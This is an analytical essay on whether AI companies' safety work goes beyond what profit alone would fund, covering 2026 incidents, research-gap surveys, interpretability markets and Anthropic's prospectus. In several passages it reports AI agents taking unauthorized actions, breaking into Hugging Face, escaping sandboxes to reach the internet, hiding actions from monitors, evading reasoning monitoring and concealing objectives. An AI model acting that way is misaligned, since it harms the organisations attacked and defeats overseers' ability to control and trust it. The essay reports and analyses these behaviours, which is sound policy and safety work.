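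Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a security drive that began in early April, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Product teams stopped work on most new features in the meantime, and most of the reassigned teams had met their goals by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer alongside the pauses, but it wasn't part of the same response. The transfer is evidence of what Anthropic would do before a public failure, but not of how the company reacts to one.

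Anthropic's explanation is largely commercial. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and its old access controls were no longer adequate for its internal agents. If the model were stolen, the company would lose one of its main assets, and customers pay for reliability and privacy. Most of the transfer is therefore probably part of the baseline, even though some customers had to wait for features they wanted.

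Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Much of this work would make a better coding agent. But Anthropic had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which it worried could teach a model to hide what it was thinking. Few customers would notice that fault, so the work to prevent it is a better candidate for credit than the 150 engineers. A developer that reads its agents' reasoning to protect its own systems would still have a selfish reason to do some of that work.

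### Is the new baseline high enough?

The responses to the incidents are fairly good evidence that a public failure raises the baseline level of safety effort, much as it did for the invented company, but much weaker evidence that the new level is enough to keep people safe.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that put decoy targets around the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often two models went for the decoys. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often the same models completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations. Neither test used the safeguards that protect OpenAI's ordinary products.

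| Unauthorised behaviour in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to reach a decoy target (OpenAI) | 56% | 0% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack (UK institute) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in one test and much more dangerous in the other. The tests differ in many ways, and the institute warned that awareness of the simulation might have affected the results. A more capable model may also complete more of the attacks it starts. But OpenAI may have been better at fixing the behaviour that had just embarrassed it than at fixing the underlying fault, since a company acting from self-interest would naturally start with behaviour that had drawn news coverage.

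Better monitoring also did not guarantee a quick response. OpenAI's rules, described in August, required staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI missed the 30-minute deadline less than five weeks after announcing it.

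During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws before resuming training on October 1. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that they had not verified this. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra then evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra had.

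Outside investigators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and promised to keep working with outside evaluators. The researchers called the explanation a pretext. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if the researchers are, OpenAI was paying for more monitoring while discouraging its staff from discussing problems with people who could check it.

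### Credit for a response that came too late

Some people would give OpenAI no credit for its work after July. If the company monitored its tests properly only after outsiders suffered a break-in, its earlier baseline was too low, and the new spending only corrects that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this view, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

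The earlier baseline was clearly too low for Hugging Face. Whether it was too low for OpenAI's own interests depends partly on what its executives believed. Suppose a break-in would cost a developer $2 billion, and monitoring that would prevent it costs $100 million a year. An executive who puts the yearly chance of a break-in at 1% expects to lose $20 million a year, so she doesn't buy the monitoring. After an incident, she puts the chance at 20%, expects to lose $400 million a year, and buys the monitoring. The agents were just as dangerous before the incident, but she had underestimated them, and another company bore part of the loss.

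A developer can therefore raise its baseline by looking for bad news. If someone investigates a strange message in May, executives have a reason to spend more on safety in June. If executives prefer not to know, the baseline stays low until something goes wrong, and the company can then present its catching up as unusual caution. Giving full credit for a large response would favour the developer that had neglected the risk most, because it would have the most to catch up on.

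Hindsight makes it easy to judge OpenAI too harshly, though. It had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use because it thought misbehavior there would be the most dangerous. It ran the hacking tests partly to learn what safeguards its models would need before release.

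## Safety research with no obvious customer

The safety work that developers rushed to fund in the summer of 2026 dealt with agents they were already running. Other research concerns faults that no product has yet shown, or harm that nobody could trace to one company. Four common examples show why the commercial baseline is probably low for this kind of work:

- Some researchers deliberately train a simple model to misbehave, for instance by deceiving people, and then test whether safety training removes the fault. Customers have no use for a model built to misbehave, and the results mostly concern future systems.
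- Others try to detect deception by looking for signs that a model's answer differs from what it has learned to be true. Buyers want accurate answers, but few of them yet worry about a model that behaves well only during tests.
- Research on interacting AI systems studies harm that arises between them, as when pricing programs from rival sellers keep prices high together. Each buyer pays for its own system, and nobody is sure whom to blame for the combined result.
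- Work on safety by design aims to build systems that people can prove to be safe, instead of testing finished models for faults. There is no product to buy yet, and the first ones may be less capable than ordinary models.

### What companies published up to 2024

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for gaps in AI companies' safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to the research approach it fitted best. Nine approaches had at least one paper, and they added two more that people outside the companies were exploring.

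Companies keep some research to themselves, so the three researchers also considered how each approach could help a company's reputation with customers and recruits, its dealings with regulators, and the usefulness of its products. They judged incentives by approach rather than by company and ignored leaders' values, partly because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. The result is close to a rough estimate of which research belongs to the commercial baseline.

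| Approach | Papers | Main incentive or obstacle | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful | Stays popular |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts recruits, may help improve models | Stays popular |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows use in riskier jobs | Stays popular |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators | Stays popular |
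| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could make agents less useful | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes answers more reliable | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | Offers no product soon | Stays neglected |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Avoids privacy and misuse scandals | Some growth |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | Risks bad publicity and lawsuits | Stays neglected |
| Interacting AI systems | 0 | Blame is hard to assign | Stays neglected |
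| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | Little publicity, but allows wider use | Some growth |

The four most popular approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four have fairly clear commercial uses. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at doing what users ask. Companies had less reason to study more speculative versions, such as having two copies of a model argue while a human judges the debate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to focus on versions that would pay off quickly, so an approach can look well funded while its long-term parts remain neglected.

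Studying deliberately misaligned models can hurt a company, which is a bigger obstacle than the lack of customers. A company that demonstrates deception in a model may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It may also find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident, because it knew about the danger. A selfish company might turn down this research even if a donor offered to pay for it. The donor would then have little reason to worry about replacing money the company would have spent anyway, but would need to find researchers who could do the work without the company's help.

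Governments and donors had begun to fill some of the gaps. A British government agency had committed £59 million to one version of safety by design. In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest called on governments and philanthropists to do more.

### What has changed since then

The forecast has held up unevenly. By early 2026, Anthropic had published work of this kind, including an open-source copy of a deliberately misaligned model and a comparison of lie-detection methods. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic's researchers pioneered the study of misaligned models and might continue it even against commercial incentives. If they were right about the incentives, the early work is a good candidate for safety research that would not have happened for commercial reasons alone.

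The case for Anthropic's more recent experiments is weaker, because this kind of research had no customer in 2024 but now helps to protect a product. The model that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks was deliberately misaligned too, but by the time the company described the experiment, its own agents had broken into real organisations and it badly needed to understand why.

Honesty research has also become more commercial, as Delaney and colleagues predicted. Since the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, developers have had an obvious selfish reason to catch agents that lie about their work. They have less reason to look for a model that conceals its aims until it is much more capable, although the same methods might help with both.

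Control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer, had no papers in the 2024 count. One method is to have a weaker but more trusted model check its code. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024) asked why Delaney and colleagues had not listed control as neglected, since companies seemed to have little incentive to pursue it. Delaney and colleagues had found no conflict between control and companies' interests, and expected companies to adopt it if outsiders showed that it was promising. OpenAI has since spent heavily on monitoring its models, and the break-in at Hugging Face probably did more to justify that expense than any outside paper.

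The incidents gave companies less reason to study how systems from different developers interact. All the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to divide the blame between developers. The incidents also did little to promote safety by design, because OpenAI and Anthropic responded by adding monitors and stronger barriers around their existing models. A donor who wants to avoid paying for what developers would fund anyway should probably still look at these two areas first.

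### Problems that appear after release

Strauss and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that companies spend too much of their research on models in the laboratory and too little on what happens to the people who use them. Of the 9,439 papers in their collection, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of the whole set for words linked to high-stakes problems, such as "misinformation" or "hallucinations".

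Companies published fewer papers than universities overall, so raw counts make every subject look neglected by companies. The following rates, calculated from the counts that Strauss and colleagues give, allow for this:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
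| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Accuracy made up about twice as large a share of company papers as of university papers. Misinformation, which mostly harms people who are not the developer's customers, made up about a third as large a share. This is roughly consistent with companies concentrating on faults that their customers pay them to fix. Medicine fits this explanation less well because hospitals also pay for accurate products, but a company may prefer to leave clinical research to medical schools. The numbers are also small. The row on persuasion, flattery and addiction represents about six company papers, and no paper from either group dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

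The two studies find different gaps partly because they define safety research differently. Delaney and colleagues counted only technical research on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and excluded work on fixing systems already in use. Strauss and colleagues counted research on every stage of a product's life, including its effects on ordinary users. They took some of their papers from the IAPS dataset, so different sources don't fully explain the disagreement.

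The two teams also worry about different harms. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts speculative future disasters ahead of present ones. Someone who fears those future disasters could look at the same papers and complain that companies neglect future risks. Both complaints can be fair, because much of the published research is on training models to follow human preferences. That research improves products but reveals fairly little about whether users become dependent on a chatbot or whether a future model might escape human control.

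The reasons for a lack of papers probably differ by subject as well. Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot makes some lonely users more isolated. It has good reason to investigate, because it needs to know whether it might face lawsuits, but publishing the results would help anyone who sued it. Companies may therefore be doing a good deal of private research on this subject. Even if a company would have done the research anyway, it could still earn credit under the counterfactual criterion for publishing it. A company has less reason to secretly study how AI systems from several developers might collude, so a lack of papers on that subject is better evidence that little work is happening.

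### What a count of papers misses

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure what share of three companies' publications dealt with safety, using 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic, and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The share was rising at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. The post concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023.

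That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. One caveat in the post is that Anthropic may simply have started publishing more about its products. Anthropic also puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, and these seem to be missing from the count. A bigger problem is that companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models, so the total research output against which safety should be measured is mostly secret.

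Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects every year. In the first year, it publishes all the safety work and 20 of the capabilities projects, so half of its publications are about safety. In the second year, it again publishes all the safety work but publishes 60 capabilities projects to attract customers, so the safety share falls to a quarter even though the company's research has not changed.

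Even a count limited to safety papers can be inaccurate. IAPS's summary of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives a total of 61 papers because a software bug left some out; the corrected version has 80. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post that the dataset still missed about half of the company's interpretability output from the period. An IAPS researcher replied that the missing papers did not have the right words in their titles and were not on the company's website. Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it doesn't measure their quality.

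A count of papers is least informative about safety work that companies do as part of running a product. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering practices in their collection, yet Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 suggest that a developer may spend heavily on filtering when it releases a powerful model. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a subject is outside the baseline unless there is also reason to think companies gain little from it.

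### Interpretability finds customers

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is a good test of where the baseline lies. Researchers look for patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts, such as deception or unsafe code. They can sometimes change the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening a pattern. If the method becomes reliable enough, it might reveal a dangerous aim that isn't apparent from a model's answers.

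In 2024, Delaney and colleagues thought that most customers would barely notice progress in interpretability. Its clearest commercial benefit was in recruitment, because impressive research attracts skilled people. Understanding models better might also help a company improve them, but nobody could say how. A company that could explain its models' decisions would find it easier to comply with a law requiring explanations, but its success might also encourage governments to pass such a law. Anthropic had written most of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that its values and history might explain this better than incentives shared by all companies.

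Since then, investors have put a good deal of money into companies that sell interpretability. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the start-up's investors. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* claims that the company used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, and names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among its partners. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of Goodfire's first customers was Prima Mente, a healthcare AI start-up. Goodfire reports that it studied the inner workings of a Prima Mente model and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease.

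These are a company's claims about its own product, and a high valuation reflects investors' hopes for future earnings rather than past sales. But if the hallucination result holds up, any developer would want the technique, and research to improve it would belong to the baseline. The same would be true of interpretability research that helps scientists make profitable discoveries.

Looking for hidden aims in an advanced model is still a different use. Prima Mente can benefit from a discovery about Alzheimer's disease without learning whether some future model might deceive its makers. But customers could end up paying for much of the work, because the basic tools are similar. In 2020, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* already described research on making models transparent as useful for capabilities, for present-day safety and for aligning much more advanced systems. Such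 research was a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a survey the post cites.

The date of a funding decision therefore matters. If Anthropic funded interpretability in 2022 when a purely commercial company would not have, the work was additional, even though a market for it appeared later. A commercial company might still have funded some of that work because it helped with recruitment. A company that starts a similar programme in 2026 has a weaker claim to credit, since it can also expect the research to improve its products. Similarly, a donor would probably add more by funding tests of whether interpretability can detect a deceptive model than by funding general tools that a start-up could sell.

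### The weakest grades in the index

The July 2026 AI Safety Index suggests that the industry as a whole still does worst on the kind of safety that customers ask for least. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, and grades were lowest for existential safety, which concerns the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. Grades for current harms were generally better. Anthropic got a B−, and Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which both failed on existential safety, each got a C−.

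The best grade had hardly moved since the previous edition, in which, according to The Independent, no company had scored above a D for existential risk. The reviewers acknowledged the leading companies' efforts but called them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted that interpretability and reading a model's written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". Their recommendations to Anthropic included taking prevention as seriously as detection. A company could therefore spend much more on interpretability and still not satisfy them.

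Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers who doubted those risks might have given better grades. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

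The grades do not measure spending either. A company could get a D because it did little research on existential safety, or because it did a lot but nobody yet knows how to solve the problem. The index also uses only evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, more than a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect how developers responded to it.

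## The developers' argument that safe products and profitable products coincide

In response to the worry that they neglect whatever customers do not ask for, developers argue that safe products and profitable products are largely the same, so a company that works hard on one will end up with the other. Anthropic is a good test of this argument because it calls itself a safety company and had to describe its business to investors in the autumn of 2026.

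Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation in the prospectus it filed on October 26. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company added its third-quarter results to the filing on November 2 and set a price range on November 10, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Trading began on November 19. Investors had paid $83 a share, and the price closed that day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

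### Why safety might pay

The argument combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

One argument is that making a model safer also makes it more useful. The classic evidence is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers and rank the model's answers, then trained GPT-3 to produce the kind they ranked highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When a task required the model to rely on a supplied text, the new models invented information about half as often (21% of the time instead of 41%). The final stage of training for the largest version used less than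 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, generalized from results like these, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that better techniques for alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends) lead to better capabilities and vice versa. In an essay that year, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately. But he added that safety progress had to speed up relative to capabilities progress, which suggests that the two don't always advance together.

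Another claim is that trust attracts customers. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in December 2025 that nobody asks for a less safe product. She compared publishing a model's faults to a car maker publishing film of its crash tests. Seeing the dummy go through the windscreen is alarming, but a buyer who learns that the company then fixed the car may prefer it. Fortune reported around the same time that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win over large companies.

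Developers also argue that revenue pays for safety research. Some faults appear only in the most capable models, which cost billions of dollars to build. A company with no sales would have to study weaker models or ask a rival for access.

Finally, a successful safe company may lead its rivals to adopt its safety practices, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In a 2024 interview with Fridman, he used interpretability as his example. Anthropic had published interpretability research for years without a commercial use for it, and other companies then started their own programmes, some because Anthropic's work inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible. Anthropic lost an advantage each time this happened, but he thought the industry as a whole became safer.

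The first two claims are about whether safety work earns back its cost. The claim about revenue is much weaker, because even a company with dangerous products can afford safety research if it is profitable. A race to the top could help the public even if Anthropic lost money by starting it.

### Being profitable and making the most profit

Executives who argue that safety is good for business usually compare a careful company with a careless one. The counterfactual criterion instead requires comparing what a company spends on safety with the amount that would be most profitable.

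The invented company from the economic argument shows the difference. It gained 300 · ln(1 + s/50) from spending s on safety, while every dollar spent on capabilities earned $2. If the 300 becomes 900 once harm to everyone else counts, the gains from putting money into safety instead of capabilities are as follows, in millions of dollars a year:

| Safety spending | Gain to the company | Gain to society |
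|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 108 | 524 |
| 100 | 130 | 789 |
| 200 | 83 | 1,048 |
| 400 | −141 | 1,178 |

Safety and profit rise together until a company spends 100 on safety. Beyond that, each dollar still benefits society but reduces the company's profit. A company that spends 200 can honestly tell investors that it earns 83 more than a competitor that spends nothing on safety, although it earns 47 less than it would by spending 100.

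Anthropic's rapid growth is good evidence that customers do not punish a company for a reputation for safety, but it doesn't show whether the company's last dollar of safety spending paid for itself. If one company spent four times as much on safety as another and both grew quickly, both would look like proof that safety sells.

### What buyers notice

Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests works best for faults that buyers can see. A bank that tries two models for a month can count the false statements each one makes, but it can't tell whether the yearly chance that someone uses a model to start an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. In either case, the bank will almost certainly see no epidemic during the trial. A developer that reduced this risk tenfold would have to persuade the bank to trust its claim.

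Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Their most common measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Buyers apply these measures after they buy a product, and Futurum thinks they are paying more attention to reliability and security. But a safeguard that makes a model slower or more expensive counts against it on both measures.

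Claude's sales also depend on what individual users think of it. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic told investors in a filing that individuals who like the product become advocates for it at work, and called them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". If office sales start with people who enjoyed using Claude at home, users' taste for flattery can influence what a business buys. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour are not yet fully understood.

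Even a buyer who could see every risk might not pay to reduce the risks to other people. InstructGPT is an early example. It wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful text, but more when they asked for toxic text, because it was better at following instructions. Both changes made it a better product, but the second was bad for the people the text was about.

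A prospectus has a similar gap because it is meant to tell investors how they could lose money, so it covers harm to third parties mainly where that harm might also hurt the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

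The developers' argument is stronger for a more valuable company, which has more to lose from a disaster. At the $2 trillion that Anthropic was briefly worth on its first day of trading, the biology filter from the earlier example would save shareholders about $200 million a year, roughly twice as much as before. That is still less than the $300 million it costs. Insurers could not easily make up the difference either. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

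Some critics doubt that AI companies define "safe" correctly. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West argued in a 2025 paper, *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security*, that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones and now decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable. In older fields such as nuclear power, engineers have to show that a system meets a limit that society has accepted. If Khlaaf and West are right, the claim that safe products sell is weaker than it sounds, because the companies selling the products also choose the standard for safety. They also object to the industry's emphasis on speculative existential risks. Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint, that the prospectus plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem to make a company with a grand mission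 sound as normal as possible.

### Models that are harder to judge

InstructGPT's training worked because contractors could usually tell which of two answers was better. If a future model writes a million lines of code or designs a drug, the people rating it may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good. Training on their ratings would still produce a model that customers like, but customers' approval would no longer be much evidence that the model is safe.

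According to Nolan, Anthropic gave investors a related warning that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are might decline as a result. That would make it hard for customers to reward alignment, because even the developer would have trouble measuring it.

Anthropic's plans could make this worse. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns alongside the plan that a model could pass on its flaws to the next one, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS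 that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

A company that uses its models to write code and carry out safety research has a strong commercial reason to make sure it can trust them, because a deceptive model could sabotage the company's products. Much research on trustworthy internal models therefore belongs to the baseline of work the company would do for profit alone. But the company also gains from moving faster, and the time needed to check a new model thoroughly is the easiest thing to cut when a competitor is close behind.

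### What the revenue pays for

Anthropic can afford safety research. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. But The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and other purchases at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. Without further growth, a year's revenue would not quite have covered that year's commitments, let alone salaries or research.

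With the money from the share sale, Anthropic could comfortably survive a delay of several months to a new model, especially since customers would keep paying for the old ones. Years of slow growth would be much harder to bear, because the company has bought computing power on the assumption that it will keep selling more capable models. Relying on revenue from those sales to pay for safety research therefore also commits the company to moving quickly.

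Shareholders should find it hard to force the company to drop safety work they dislike. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. The protection therefore depends a great deal on the founders keeping their current priorities.

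The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) cites Google as a warning. Google's founders took the company public with the motto "Don't be evil", and seven years later the Federal Trade Commission charged it with deceptively breaching its users' privacy. Google's founders had voting control too. We can't predict what one company will do from another's history, but Google's suggests that founders' voting control gives little protection if their priorities change.

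### The dilemma

If developers are right that safety is profitable, their claim to credit for funding it is weaker, because the more profitable safety work is, the more of it a purely selfish company would have funded anyway.

Suppose the invented company spends 200 on safety. With 300 in the formula, a selfish company would have spent 100, so half of the 200 is additional. If customers and courts come to care more about safety and the 300 becomes 450, the selfish company would spend 175, and only 25 is additional. If it becomes 600, the selfish company would spend 250, which is 50 more than the real company spends, even though the real company's work has not changed.

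An executive can truthfully tell investors that safety is good for business and tell the public that the company makes sacrifices for safety, but only if the two claims are about different work. Anthropic could fairly say that reducing hallucination pays for itself and that its original retention rule for Fable 5 lost it customers. It can't use the sales from reducing hallucination as evidence that the retention rule was generous.

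This is a problem only for deciding how much credit companies deserve for their safety work. If the market paid for all the safety that society needs, people would be just as safe as if companies had provided it out of kindness, and donors could spend their money elsewhere.

A developer might reply that safety work can itself create demand for safety. Few buyers in 2021 knew what to ask about a language model. If Anthropic published its models' failures, explained the risks and taught buyers to compare suppliers on safety, it helped create the market it now profits from. Calling its later safety work merely commercial would penalise the company for having succeeded.

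This is a good reply, and the counterfactual criterion can account for most of it. Suppose one of five identical companies runs a campaign that raises the figure in the formula from 300 to 450 for all of them. Each company now spends 175 on safety instead of 100, a total increase of 375. The increase becomes part of each company's baseline, but the campaign caused it, and the campaign may have been additional.

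Two things would reduce the credit a company deserves for teaching customers to value safety. First, this teaching is also good marketing for a company that expects to beat its competitors on safety, so a selfish company in Anthropic's position might have run the same campaign. Second, customers might have learned to value safety anyway, from lawsuits over chatbots or from the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the company that taught them first can claim credit only for the extra safety in the years before they would have learned.

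Sincerity complicates the comparison with a selfish company. According to Stratechery, Anthropic truly believes in its mission. A passage that White reproduces in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* suggests that such a belief might be valuable. It describes OpenAI as divided since ChatGPT turned a research lab into a product company, while Anthropic's conviction excuses one unpopular decision after another. A selfish company would want that unity and the recruits who come with it, but might be unable to fake the belief that produces them. The commercial baseline assumes that the imaginary selfish company has the same staff and public image as the real one, so it leaves out whatever the real company had to do to earn them.

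### The pledge that Anthropic removed

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that it might have to choose between safety and profit. A careful company would never need to make that choice if the two coincided completely.

Anthropic had promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The version that took effect on February 24 dropped this promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

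Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also thought that governments had acted slowly and that no developer could easily meet some of Anthropic's strictest earlier requirements alone.

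These reasons may be sound, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that customers reward safety. Anthropic expected that a company that stopped for safety would fall behind, which means it expected customers to choose the better model. In arguing for dropping the pledge, Anthropic assumed that safety and profit conflict when the danger is greatest.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the pledge existed when Anthropic was worth $4 billion, was still in place at $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion. The article avoids claiming that the valuation caused the change. Much else grew over those years, including the abilities of Anthropic's models and the number of strong competitors, so the timing is weak evidence that the valuation was the cause. Some critics do see a pattern, and a post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues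 that the company's leaders have broken or quietly walked back key safety commitments.

Anthropic's later behaviour gives some support to its defenders. Less than two months after removing the pledge, it held back its earlier Mythos-class model from general release, so it was evidently still willing to delay a product without having promised to. But it believed at the time that the model was unusually capable, and a company with a lead gives up less by waiting.

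The history of developers' safety policies is mixed evidence for the race to the top, because companies can copy each other's exceptions as well as their commitments. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within about eight months. But in April 2025, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic later moved its own policy in the same direction.

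Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that rivals have less reason to copy a safe company once it becomes a serious competitor. The opposite seems at least as likely, since companies usually copy whoever is winning customers. Whether customers like the practice probably matters more. Rivals copied a written framework, which customers either welcomed or ignored. When customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage of their data, OpenAI offered them the option of having no data stored.

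### Slowing down together

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes its central argument that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gained them even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

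A small example shows why Amodei wanted coordination. Two equal companies each decide whether to race or slow down. The numbers are one company's yearly profit, after subtracting what it expects to lose from accidents:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 80 | 15 |
| Company races | 115 | 60 |

The company earns more by racing whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and earn 60, although each would have earned 80 if both had slowed down. The safer choice is therefore more profitable for the two companies together, but not for either one acting alone.

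The call for coordination is therefore consistent with a modest version of the developers' argument, in which safety is good for the industry as a whole. But companies would not need to coordinate if customers already gave each of them enough reason to be safe.

It is harder to say how much credit the essay deserves. A selfish company would also sign an enforceable agreement to slow down, since that moves it from 60 to 80. It would be especially keen to sign if it had just fallen behind, and Amodei wrote the essay soon after OpenAI released Astra, in a quarter when Anthropic was struggling. But the proposal also invited outsiders to inspect Anthropic's work just before a share sale, when a bad report could have been very expensive.

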